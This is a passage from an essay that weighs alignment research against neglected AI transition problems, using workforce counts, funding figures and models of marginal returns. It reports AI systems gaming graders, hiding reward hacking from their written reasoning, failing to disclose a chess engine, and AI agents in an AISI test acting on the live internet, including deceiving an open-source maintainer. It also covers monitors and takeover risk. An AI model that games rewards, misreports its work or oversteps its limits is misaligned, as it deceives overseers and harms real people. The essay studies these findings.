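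The model treats every future without a catastrophe as equally good, but Greenblatt doesn't. He guesses that a future under broadly democratic human control would achieve only 10–20% of its potential value. In the podcast he imagined a trade that would raise that share from 10% to 50% but also raise takeover risk from 5% to 80%. Expected value would rise slightly, from 9.5% to 10%. He thought the trade would be awful, and used it only to show how much a better future could be worth. Shlegeris considers concentration of power and bad human choices roughly comparable to takeover as threats to the value of the future. Both reject the strong version of the order argument even though they work on preventing takeover.

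A weaker version of the order argument, about timing, is more convincing. If people could study a transition problem equally well after the danger of AI takeover has passed, waiting would avoid the risk of wasted work. With a 35% risk of takeover, work done now has a 35% chance of being wasted. Some space governance work may be able to wait, unless early decisions set precedents. But a group could use AI to seize power before any AI takeover, and might then decide all the later questions itself. The order argument therefore gives people a reason to postpone some transition problems, but a much weaker reason to neglect AI-enabled coups.

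### Research that improves with the models

Returns diminish when the next unit of effort goes into a harder version of the same task. Alignment may be an exception because its subject keeps changing. Researchers in 2015 had to reason about dangerous AI without much like it to study. Hubinger thinks long-horizon training is only now reaching the point where researchers can study its dangers in "model organisms". These are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to test ways of detecting and correcting the problem. He also thinks models are becoming capable enough for researchers to try out ideas for scalable oversight that used to be impractical.

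This could make the field less crowded than it looks from a count of past work. Suppose researchers have put 5,000 person-years into alignment, but only 1,000 of those taught anyone much about the systems that will be dangerous. Setting R to 1,000 instead of 5,000 makes the next person's return five times as high. Better experiments might also raise k. These numbers are illustrative, but the effect could outweigh several years of growth in the field.

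AI tools could raise the return further. Leike wrote that Claude, Anthropic's model, was producing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll around November 2025, alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A researcher with the tools was therefore worth at least 1.1 to 1.3 researchers without them. The gain is probably much larger with the models of late 2026.

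The same tools might eventually make the next human researcher unnecessary. Leike wants an AI that is as good as his team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself to do it well. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* objected that automated researchers built from one model, or a few similar ones, would tend to make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent group to catch them. If so, human researchers would still be needed to catch those mistakes, though perhaps not many more of them.

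Late alignment work may be more productive per hour, but it depends on people who started early. Hubinger expects humans to be doing much of the work when the hard problems arrive. Developers will also have to align the automated researcher, and people who have never worked on the hard problems will struggle to direct it or judge its results. If companies are racing, the automated researcher may not have time to finish.

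The late period may already have begun. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto that November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. He puts the three-year takeover risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

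Christiano invented the standard method of training AI from human feedback and has just joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he said he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If his estimates are right, V is very high, and an experienced machine-learning researcher who could start next month has a strong reason to choose alignment. The reason is weaker for MacAskill's 20-year-old student, who would finish training just after the period Christiano is most worried about. The student's skills might be useful only if AI progress slows or Christiano is wrong about the timing.

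He mainly asks AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until the results are hard to steal, rather than to hire more alignment researchers. Otherwise, a company that later slowed down for safety could lose its lead to whoever had stolen its methods. He told Patel that fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve, according to Constantin. Someone choosing a career in response to his warning might do better to work in computer security.

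## How large alignment research is, beside capabilities and beside the neglected problems

The per-career figure derived from Greenblatt's estimates relies on a guess that 1,000 people worked on alignment research. The most detailed public count, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, is lower. It lists 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety work and estimates that they had 604 full-time workers. Another 49 organisations had about 500 people working on governance, policy and advocacy. McAleese's figures for 2022 were about 300 people in technical work and about 100 in governance, policy and advocacy.

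### The alignment workforce

McAleese estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and recent research, and described the numbers as intuitive guesses. The UK AI Security Institute has the largest technical team, with 50 people, followed by Anthropic with 40. More than half of the organisations have five people or fewer. The total of 604 people in "technical AI safety" covers more than alignment research. It includes staff at companies that sell protection against misuse of AI models, and nearly 80 people at groups such as MATS that mainly train or host other researchers.

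A curve fitted to the data shows the technical workforce growing by 21% a year. This rate is probably too low, because McAleese assumed for simplicity that every organisation has always been its present size. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. One commenter remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, when the curve shows about 50, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 30 people to 604 in ten years would be 35% a year.

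The total of 604 is probably too low as well. It includes only 85 people at three of the leading AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A commenter thought DeepMind's team had passed 40. McAleese looked for teams that work on safety full-time, and accepted that this could miss many employees who work on it some of the time. The method also misses people who do safety research at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, which is common in universities.

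Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years were higher in the 2025 version than in the 2022 version, as if each count had missed people already in the field. If the new count has the same fault, the true figure for 2025 was 50–100% higher, between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from the new assumption that organisations never change size. That makes the revisions weaker evidence of an undercount, although the company teams are still a good reason to expect one.

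No full count of AI safety staff exists for 2026, but Parmy Olson gave a partial one in a March newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

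Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the total to about 890, but Olson's figure may include people who moderate harmful content or write policy, so it can't simply be added to a count of alignment researchers. Company teams have also become harder to count. OpenAI merged safety with the rest of its research in July, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

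*Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, gives a much higher estimate of 2,000 to 3,500 full-time workers, over half of them junior people, including doctoral students. The page's categories add up to between 1,650 and 3,300, so its total is very rough. If McAleese's count of 604 grew at 21% a year for 15 months, it would reach about 770 by December 2026. Adding 50–100% for people left out of the count gives 1,150 to 1,530. The earlier guess of 1,000 is therefore reasonable, but it could easily be wrong by half in either direction.

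The R in V × k / R is the total effort so far, not this year's headcount. A field that grows steadily at 21% a year has accumulated a little over five times its latest annual effort, so with 604 workers in 2025, the total is roughly 3,200 person-years. At 35% growth, it would be only about 2,000. For a given headcount, a faster-growing field is less crowded because most of its members arrived recently.

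Many more people would like to join the field. By one estimate from April 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships this year, and many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A field of 600 to 1,200 people that grows by 21% a year adds only 130 to 250 jobs a year, so fellows outnumber new jobs by at least eight to one. Some people probably complete two fellowships, and researchers who leave also open up jobs, but most of these fellows still can't become full-time safety researchers unless hiring speeds up greatly.

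MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but MATS is unusually prestigious. If a third of 2,000 fellows did the same, they would outnumber everyone in McAleese's technical count. The field could therefore double in about a year if employers had room for them. If it has, comparisons between alignment and a neglected problem that use 2025 figures are out of date.

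### The workforce on transition problems

No similar count seems to exist for the transition problems. McAleese's lists include two groups that clearly work on them. Forethought has eight people, and Formation Research, which studies how a bad state of the world might become permanent, has two. If these ten were the only people working on transition problems, there would be about 60 technical safety workers for each of them.

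The ratio of 60 is within Forethought's guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, but it is weak confirmation. The count of ten leaves out philosophers who study digital minds, political scientists who study AI persuasion, and employees of AI companies who work on either. Adding 50 such people would reduce the ratio to 10, while doubling the alignment count would only raise it to 120, so the smaller field most needs an accurate count.

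The comparison also depends on where people who work on AI character are counted. MacAskill counts them outside AI safety, but training a model to be honest and to care about people is alignment research by most definitions. Suppose 40 of the company researchers in McAleese's count work mainly on character. Counting them under transition problems instead would leave 562 people in technical safety and 50 on transition problems, a ratio of about 11 to 1 instead of 60 to 1.

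The classification of character work creates a difficulty for the case for broadening. If it counts as alignment, the transition problems look most neglected, but one of MacAskill's favourite opportunities is then inside the field he considers relatively crowded. If it counts as a transition problem, he can recommend it as an alternative to alignment, but the alternatives are then much less neglected. Either classification is defensible as long as an argument uses the same one throughout.

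Some transition problems are already well funded. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, as Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. That is far more than it would cost to employ ten people at ordinary salaries. Mass unemployment may be a larger problem than the mistreatment of digital minds, but a recruit can't assume that it is also neglected.

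Suppose, as before, that digital minds matter as much as alignment but are 50 times less tractable. If 600 people work on alignment, the next person does more good on digital minds only if fewer than about 12 people already work on them. If 1,200 people work on alignment, the limit is about 24. These limits are so small that the answer could depend on whether a couple of university research groups are counted as working on digital minds.

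### Money pledged, projected and spent

Several recent funding announcements are large enough to change these numbers, but most of the money hasn't reached any charity yet, and very little of it is labelled as alignment funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the clearest example of a funder already spending. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% up on the year before, according to its chief executive's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). It was on track for $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

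Those totals also cover global health and farm animals, and the share for alignment is likely to be far smaller. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). A $36 million grant to Redwood Research in November 2025 plainly supports work against misaligned AI. Two months earlier, McAleese had estimated that Redwood had ten people. The grant comes to $3.6 million per person, so Redwood presumably plans to hire or to spend the money over several years.

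Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes describes three sources of donations. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged some of their shares, and Anthropic adds one or three shares for each one they give. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their stakes, but Anthropic describes those pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

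| Source | Amount | Status in early December 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Over $1 billion | Directed to grantees | Many causes, including AI safety |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | About $2 billion | Forecast for the year | Many causes, including AI safety |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | In the fund, with no timetable for payments | Mainly work that Anthropic doesn't do itself |
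| Anthropic employees, with company match | About $70 billion | Pledged, but most employees can't sell or give the bulk of their shares until spring | Each employee's choice |
| Anthropic founders | About $112 billion | Not legally binding | Undecided |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $130 billion or more | A stake in an unlisted company | Includes disease and resilience to AI risks |
| New giving from AI wealth | About $40 billion a year | Projection | All causes |

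The fund and employee figures use Anthropic's share price on 23 November, while the founders' figure uses the slightly lower price at which the company first sold its shares. Adding the rows together would count some money twice, because the projection in the last row includes future spending from the Anthropic and OpenAI money listed above it.

The Public Benefit Fund is the largest sum that Anthropic has actually set aside, but it may do little for alignment. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic intends to keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company and wants the fund to make other kinds of giving possible. Anthropic names AI's effects on jobs as one potential use, so the fund may do more for that transition problem than for alignment.

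Employees may give more to alignment, since many know the field well, but nobody can yet say how much. Shares they move into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors choose recipients later, could stay there for years because the law sets no minimum annual payout. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. The first $500,000 of a separate $50 million gift went to San Francisco charities, including a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme.

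The OpenAI Foundation's money is even less certain. Bradley Olson valued its 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies a company value of $500 billion. OpenAI is now trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make the same percentage worth $325 billion, but investors haven't yet agreed to that price. The stake also gives the foundation influence over the company, so it has a reason not to sell all of it.

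OpenAI hasn't listed its shares. In August 2026 its finance chief told staff it would do so in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By 1 December it had settled on the first half of 2027 and had cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

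The $40 billion projection depends on that listing. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the two companies' listings would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spend 10% of that a year, they will give away $37 billion annually, which Berger rounded up to "$40-ish billion" when he spoke to Smith. Spending 5% would halve the figure. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks AI donors may feel more urgency than their predecessors, but says few technology executives have managed to give away most of their money.

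One percent of $40 billion a year is $400 million, enough to fund 800 alignment researchers at $500,000 each, including computing power and overheads. That could roughly double the field, if employers could find 800 suitable people. The same amount spent on research into digital minds or coups would expand those fields many times over, and researchers there would probably struggle to use it. In MacAskill's economic model, a large increase in donations would make the next dollar less valuable and the next person more valuable in both areas.

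Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. Redwood, for example, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. Berger told Smith that this kind of organisation would not exist without philanthropy. One advantage of linking such organisations' income to AI valuations is that they will have more money if AI is advancing quickly and less if it has stalled. But the link could make grantees reluctant to recommend anything that would hurt the companies, such as a pause.

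### Alignment beside capabilities

Dickens's estimate that capabilities spending is about 100 times alignment spending is hard to check, partly because some work counts as both. Training a model from human feedback makes it better at following instructions and also a better product. An AI company could count the same salary as safety or capabilities spending, depending on which total it wanted to look larger.

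Parmy Olson's figures give a ratio in a clearer unit, employees. If 3.4% of employees at the four companies work on safety, there are about 28 other employees for each safety worker. The 28 include salespeople and lawyers, so the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers is smaller. But counting employees leaves out computing power, one of the largest costs of making AI more powerful.

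The gap is wider when measured in money. *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that employing the world's dedicated safety workforce costs $550 million to $1.3 billion a year. Anthropic's listing alone raised 60 to 150 times as much. The company will spend that money over several years, and not all of it on capabilities, but several other companies are also spending heavily. Dickens's figure of 100 to 1 is therefore believable as an order of magnitude.

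*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses another measure, the safety share of publications at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It warns that DeepMind's figure comes from an index of papers, while the other two come from what the companies chose to feature on their websites. DeepMind's share is probably closer to how its researchers spend their time. By this measure, a company that publishes its safety work but keeps its best capabilities work secret would look much more careful than it is.

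The trend in the ratio of capabilities staff to safety staff is as uncertain as its current level. A commenter on McAleese's count thought the capabilities workforce was growing by 30–40% a year, against 21% for technical safety. At those rates, the ratio would double in about five to ten years. But if the safety workforce has grown by 35% a year since 2015, the ratio has hardly changed.

### Why the ratio doesn't settle the marginal return

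Suppose the ratio is exactly 100 to 1. It is tempting to conclude that one more alignment researcher must be extremely valuable, but that depends on how the two kinds of effort combine. Let s be the effort that goes into safety and c the effort that goes into capabilities. One simple model makes the chance of a good outcome equal to safety's share of the total:

s / (s + c)

The gain from one more small unit of safety effort is the slope of this expression with respect to s:

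c / (s + c)²

With s at 1 and c at 10, the slope is 10/121, or about 0.083. If c rises to 100 while s stays at 1, the slope falls to 100/10,201, or about 0.0098. The ratio of c to s has grown tenfold, and in this model the next unit of safety effort does about an eighth as much good.

The model assumes that safety needs as much effort as capabilities to have an even chance of success. That seems far too pessimistic, since a small team can sometimes find a fix that works for every AI model a company builds. If safety effort only has to be 1% as large as capabilities effort for an even chance, the expression becomes s / (s + 0.01c). The same rise in c from 10 to 100 then increases the slope from 0.083 to 0.25, which makes the next unit of safety effort three times as valuable.

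Under logarithmic returns, success depends on k × ln(s/c) plus a constant, where s is the amount of safety work and c is the amount of capabilities work. This is the same as k × ln(s) − k × ln(c) plus a constant, so the slope with respect to s is k/s, whatever c is. More capabilities work makes everyone less safe, but it doesn't change how much the next safety researcher adds.

| How safety depends on effort | Gain per small unit of s when s = 1 and c = 10 | The same gain when c = 100 |
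|---|---|---|
| s / (s + c) | 0.083 | 0.0098 |
| s / (s + 0.01c) | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 × ln(s/c) + constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The same increase in capabilities spending can thus make the next alignment researcher more valuable, less valuable or equally valuable. In the first two models, another unit of safety effort does the most good when success and failure are about equally likely, and less when safety is nearly hopeless or nearly assured. Dickens would need to know roughly how much safety work each unit of capabilities work requires to use the ratio as an argument for joining alignment research.

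The ratio has another weakness as a reply to people who want a broader agenda. Capabilities spending also hastens the arrival of digital minds and of AI systems that could help someone stage a coup. If alignment gets a hundredth of what capabilities get, and the transition problems get a sixtieth of what alignment gets, then capabilities spending is 6,000 times as large as spending on the transition problems. Anyone who thinks a lopsided ratio shows where the next person should work ought to see an even stronger case for the transition problems than for alignment.

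### What the ratio does support

A 100 to 1 ratio is good evidence that companies and governments could afford much more alignment research. Doubling it would cost about 1% of what they spend on capabilities. Past projects also suggest that the present workforce is small for an important technical problem. In the comments on his count, McAleese compared the alignment workforce with those of the Human Genome Project, which had roughly 3,000 researchers, and Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, which had about 2,000. These figures came from a chatbot with web search, so they are approximate.

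McAleese took the comparison to mean that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major problem. A reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. Both points are sensible, but neither establishes how many people the field needs. McAleese's own examples ranged from the law of gravitation, which took one person, to the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000. The field's size is consistent with it being badly understaffed, but we can't tell whether more people would help without knowing something about the remaining problems.

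Capabilities spending can also be evidence about the stakes. Investors wouldn't put $81.3 billion into one company's shares unless they expected AI to become much more useful, and more powerful AI could do more damage if it were misaligned. That is a reason to raise V, but the same reasoning raises the stakes of coups and some other transition problems. Heavy spending strengthens the case for alignment over those problems only if it makes AI takeover more likely relative to the other dangers.

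The ratio is most useful as an argument for moving money and people from capabilities to safety. Suppose, as before, that alignment has 1,000 researchers and k is 0.1. Under logarithmic returns, one more researcher solves about 0.01% of the problem, while doubling the whole effort solves about 7%. If moving 1% of AI companies' capabilities effort into alignment would double it, somebody with a one in 700 chance of persuading them to do so would do about as much good in expectation as the extra researcher, and somebody with a one in 100 chance would do seven times as much.

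This assumes that the companies would move people who are good at alignment research rather than rename existing work. It also leaves out what the companies would have done without persuasion. Even so, a very lopsided ratio is a better argument for campaigning, regulation or work inside an AI company than for becoming the 1,001st alignment researcher.

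## How much of alignment is solved

It is hard to judge how useful the next alignment researcher would be from the size of the field without some idea of what is left to do. Well-informed people disagree about what is left, and some of them have become much more optimistic over the past year.

### Why some researchers expect alignment to work

In the 2010s, many people in AI thought developers might have to align a dangerous system on the first attempt. They also weren't sure a machine could learn what people value. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating that in 2019, according to Transformer. AlphaGo Zero, a leading system of the time, had learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, which gave it no obvious way to pick up human values. Language models learn a good deal about those values from the vast amount of human writing they are trained on.

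Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job in December 2025, says in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that he is fairly but not fully convinced of the title's claim. He argues that AI companies have used more and more reinforcement learning, which older theories expected to produce alien goals, but the models have mostly become better at doing what their developers intend.

One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI. A model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade on inside information under pressure from its managers. He thinks the model had inferred that the managers wanted the trade. In the same study, instructions that strongly discouraged such behaviour reduced its rate to nearly 0%, and instructions that encouraged it raised the rate to nearly 100%.

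He also cites Cundy and Gleave, who trained a simple detector to recognise lies from a model's internal activity and then used the detector's output to reward the model. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. The detector kept working throughout training, although the model might have learned to fool it instead.

One objection is that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. Garriga-Alonso replies that such models would also be too weak to hide their plans, and nobody has caught one plotting a takeover in its written reasoning. This reply is good if the written reasoning fairly reflects what drives the model's behavior.

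He would now turn to problems such as factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and making sure nobody becomes dictator forever. Several of these are transition problems. But he is leaving alignment mainly because he thinks there is little risk left to remove, whereas MacAskill recommends the same move even to people who think the risk is substantial.

Dalrymple cut his estimate of extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8% for similar reasons. He thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected, and he is hopeful about using AI to help oversee stronger AI.

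Much of this good news didn't come from alignment research. Companies trained models on human text because it made the models more capable. Garriga-Alonso says progress has been gradual partly because each new model costs so much. If people lowered their risk estimates for those reasons, the change is weak evidence of what alignment researchers have achieved or what another researcher could achieve. Cundy and Gleave's experiment is better evidence because its results came from research.

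The computer scientist Boaz Barak is less optimistic. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he wrote that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. If a model fails on 1% of important tasks and people give it 1,000 of them, it fails ten times. If its successor fails on only 0.1% but people trust it with 100,000 such tasks, it fails 100 times.

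Barak thinks developers still haven't fully dealt with dishonesty, with attacks that trick models into misbehaving, or with reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Developers also have to learn to monitor huge numbers of AI agents working together. Barak is most encouraged that models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use some models to watch others. If models did start to scheme or collude, he warns, it would be hard even to measure how aligned they are.

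For someone choosing a career, his account of what is missing is more useful than his estimate of how much is missing. He thinks alignment needs ways to turn more computing power into honesty, obedience and better monitoring through many rounds of experiments, rather than one clever idea. If so, more effort should help, though some of it will be computing power rather than people. But he says the worst news is that society isn't ready for AI, and his examples include the lack of laws to protect democracy. Someone who agreed with all this could reasonably decide to work on preventing AI-enabled coups.

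Neither Garriga-Alonso nor Dalrymple seems to have published a revised view since, so their estimates, like Barak's assessment, predate several findings from the second half of 2026.

### Models that work for the grader

Garriga-Alonso's main observation has another possible explanation. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. A model could earn high scores because it does what its developers want, or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

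Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took saved versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

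Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that prioritized its developers' wishes would have kept the promise more often in the first case, where OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The late version did the opposite and followed the grader's supposed wishes, sometimes acknowledging the conflict in its reasoning.

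The method had passed a sensible check on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which the researchers had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. The researchers also tested versions that had learned to cheat on tests. Training the model to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

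These results are strong, but they come from versions of o3 that had no safety training, which OpenAI's customers don't use. The tendency to side with the grader also grew on only some tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after similar reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

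The difference might come from how varied the training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many settings. Seeking reward is one of them, because guessing what the grader wants can work on any task, unlike a trick that only works on one kind.

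*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, makes the same prediction. In it, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking requires multiplying the variety of training by roughly the same factor. Olmo's result would fit this prediction if its training was less varied than o3's, but one failed replication can't establish that.

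Garriga-Alonso could point out that the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Training still had a lot of control over it. But that control depends on the grader rewarding the right behaviour, and that will likely be harder to ensure once models do work nobody can check.

The study also weakens good results on alignment tests as evidence of success, since a reward-seeking model may do well by recognising what the tests reward. The standard remedy is to add training examples on which the bad strategy fails. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will do well on those examples too.

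### A test that reached real people

In late July 2026, some AI agents misbehaved outside their test environment while attempting cyber security challenges set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. The actions occurred in ten of the attempts, and 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

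In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI knows of no resulting harm, but the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it as saying it had never before seen such severe, unprompted deception against a real person.

The test was partly to blame. AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. Cyber Daily also reports that the testers hadn't thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training not to manipulate people. In August, AISI wasn't sure how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. The agent might therefore have acted like the stock trader, which did what it thought its managers wanted. If so, a clear prohibition might have prevented most of the behaviour.

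Doubt about what a model believes also affects ordinary alignment tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Better tests can reduce this problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated situations that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use.

There is also some evidence of improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But what counts as cheating can depend on a few words in the prompt. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed the help.

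Hoang then added a file that defined ability as what the model could work out for itself. Astra read the definition, played five games without the program and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, but a drop from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is very unlikely to be chance. Much of this apparent cheating was a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, but the failure to mention the program is harder to excuse.

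### Less talk of cheating, more silent cheating

Garriga-Alonso's argument also relies on models' written reasoning, and a mistake at Google provided evidence about that. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking took account of what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google analysed the run for its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

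During training, the model used words associated with hacking 61% less often, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. It failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so it is fairly clear that the penalty caused the increase in omissions.

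This shows that suspicious behaviour can rise while suspicious reasoning falls, so the absence of takeover plots from models' reasoning is weaker evidence than it was. It doesn't show that Google's released models hide their cheating. Anthropic also monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled. Højmark and colleagues report that this happened even where neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

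Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test that measures the ability didn't exist yet.

### What an unsolved problem says about the next researcher

Together, these findings support Leike and Hubinger's view that alignment isn't solved, but they don't show that another alignment researcher would achieve much. A problem can remain unsolved because few people have worked on it, which makes R small in the formula V × k / R and the next person valuable. It can also remain unsolved because work on it rarely helps, in which case k is small and the next person may achieve almost nothing.

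*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares alignment with older problems, using rough estimates of effort that mostly came from chatbots. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Boiler inspectors did about two-thirds of that work, and another inspector could always check more boilers. Mathematicians have spent perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The question is still open, and another thousand person-years of similar work might have made no difference.

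By the same method, alignment has had between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work. That range overlaps both of the others, so the comparison can't show which of them alignment resembles. The article's guess is that alignment will be like nuclear or air safety, where engineers add one precaution after another until the risk is low enough. This picture is encouraging for new recruits, but it would be wrong if controlling something much smarter than people requires a breakthrough that very few researchers are looking for.

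The article also guesses that alignment is 10–20% done and recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate. Suppose 10,000 person-years have solved 15% of the problem. If future work is as productive as past work, another 10,000 will solve another 15%. But if returns have been logarithmic since the first ten person-years, the first 15% took about ten doublings of total work, and the next 10,000 person-years are only one more doubling, which will solve about 1.5%. In both cases 85% of the problem is unsolved today, but the next 10,000 person-years solve ten times as much in the first case as in the second.

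Cases where a small team got something to work are more direct evidence. Cundy and Gleave, for example, cut lying by four-fifths in their test setting, though Garriga-Alonso doesn't mention any company that has adopted their method. He also describes work at Anthropic on models that learn to cheat in training and then start misbehaving in other ways. When researchers told the model during training that the cheating was allowed, the wider misbehaviour became less common. This fix takes very little work, but Højmark and colleagues caution that it is only partly effective and can still have unwanted effects.

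Google's mistaken penalty is closer to company practice. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. A modest analysis can therefore support a rule that applies to very large training runs. But Google already had the rule and failed to follow it. A careful engineer who checked which text the penalty was computed from might have done more good in this case than someone with a new theory of alignment.

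People also remember these examples because they succeeded. We can't tell from them how many two-person projects led nowhere, so we can't use them to estimate the average return, let alone the return from adding one more person.

Nobody has measured what doubling the alignment field would achieve, or what the last doubling did. The technical workforce roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025 by McAleese's count, and models became better behaved over the same period. But the models also became more capable, and companies changed how they trained them. Separating these causes would require something like two companies with similar models and very different numbers of alignment researchers. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk under different plans are probably the closest substitute from an expert, but they combine extra research with extra time and political will.

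The projects by Hoang and vigji suggest that newcomers can still do useful work. Hoang changed one instruction and altered the meaning of a worrying result. vigji's replication, which began as a training course project, tested whether an important finding holds for another model. Neither needed a large team. But the most worrying results about reward-seeking came from unreleased versions of o3, which Apollo could study only because it worked with OpenAI. Outside researchers without similar access may be much less useful, even if many important questions remain.

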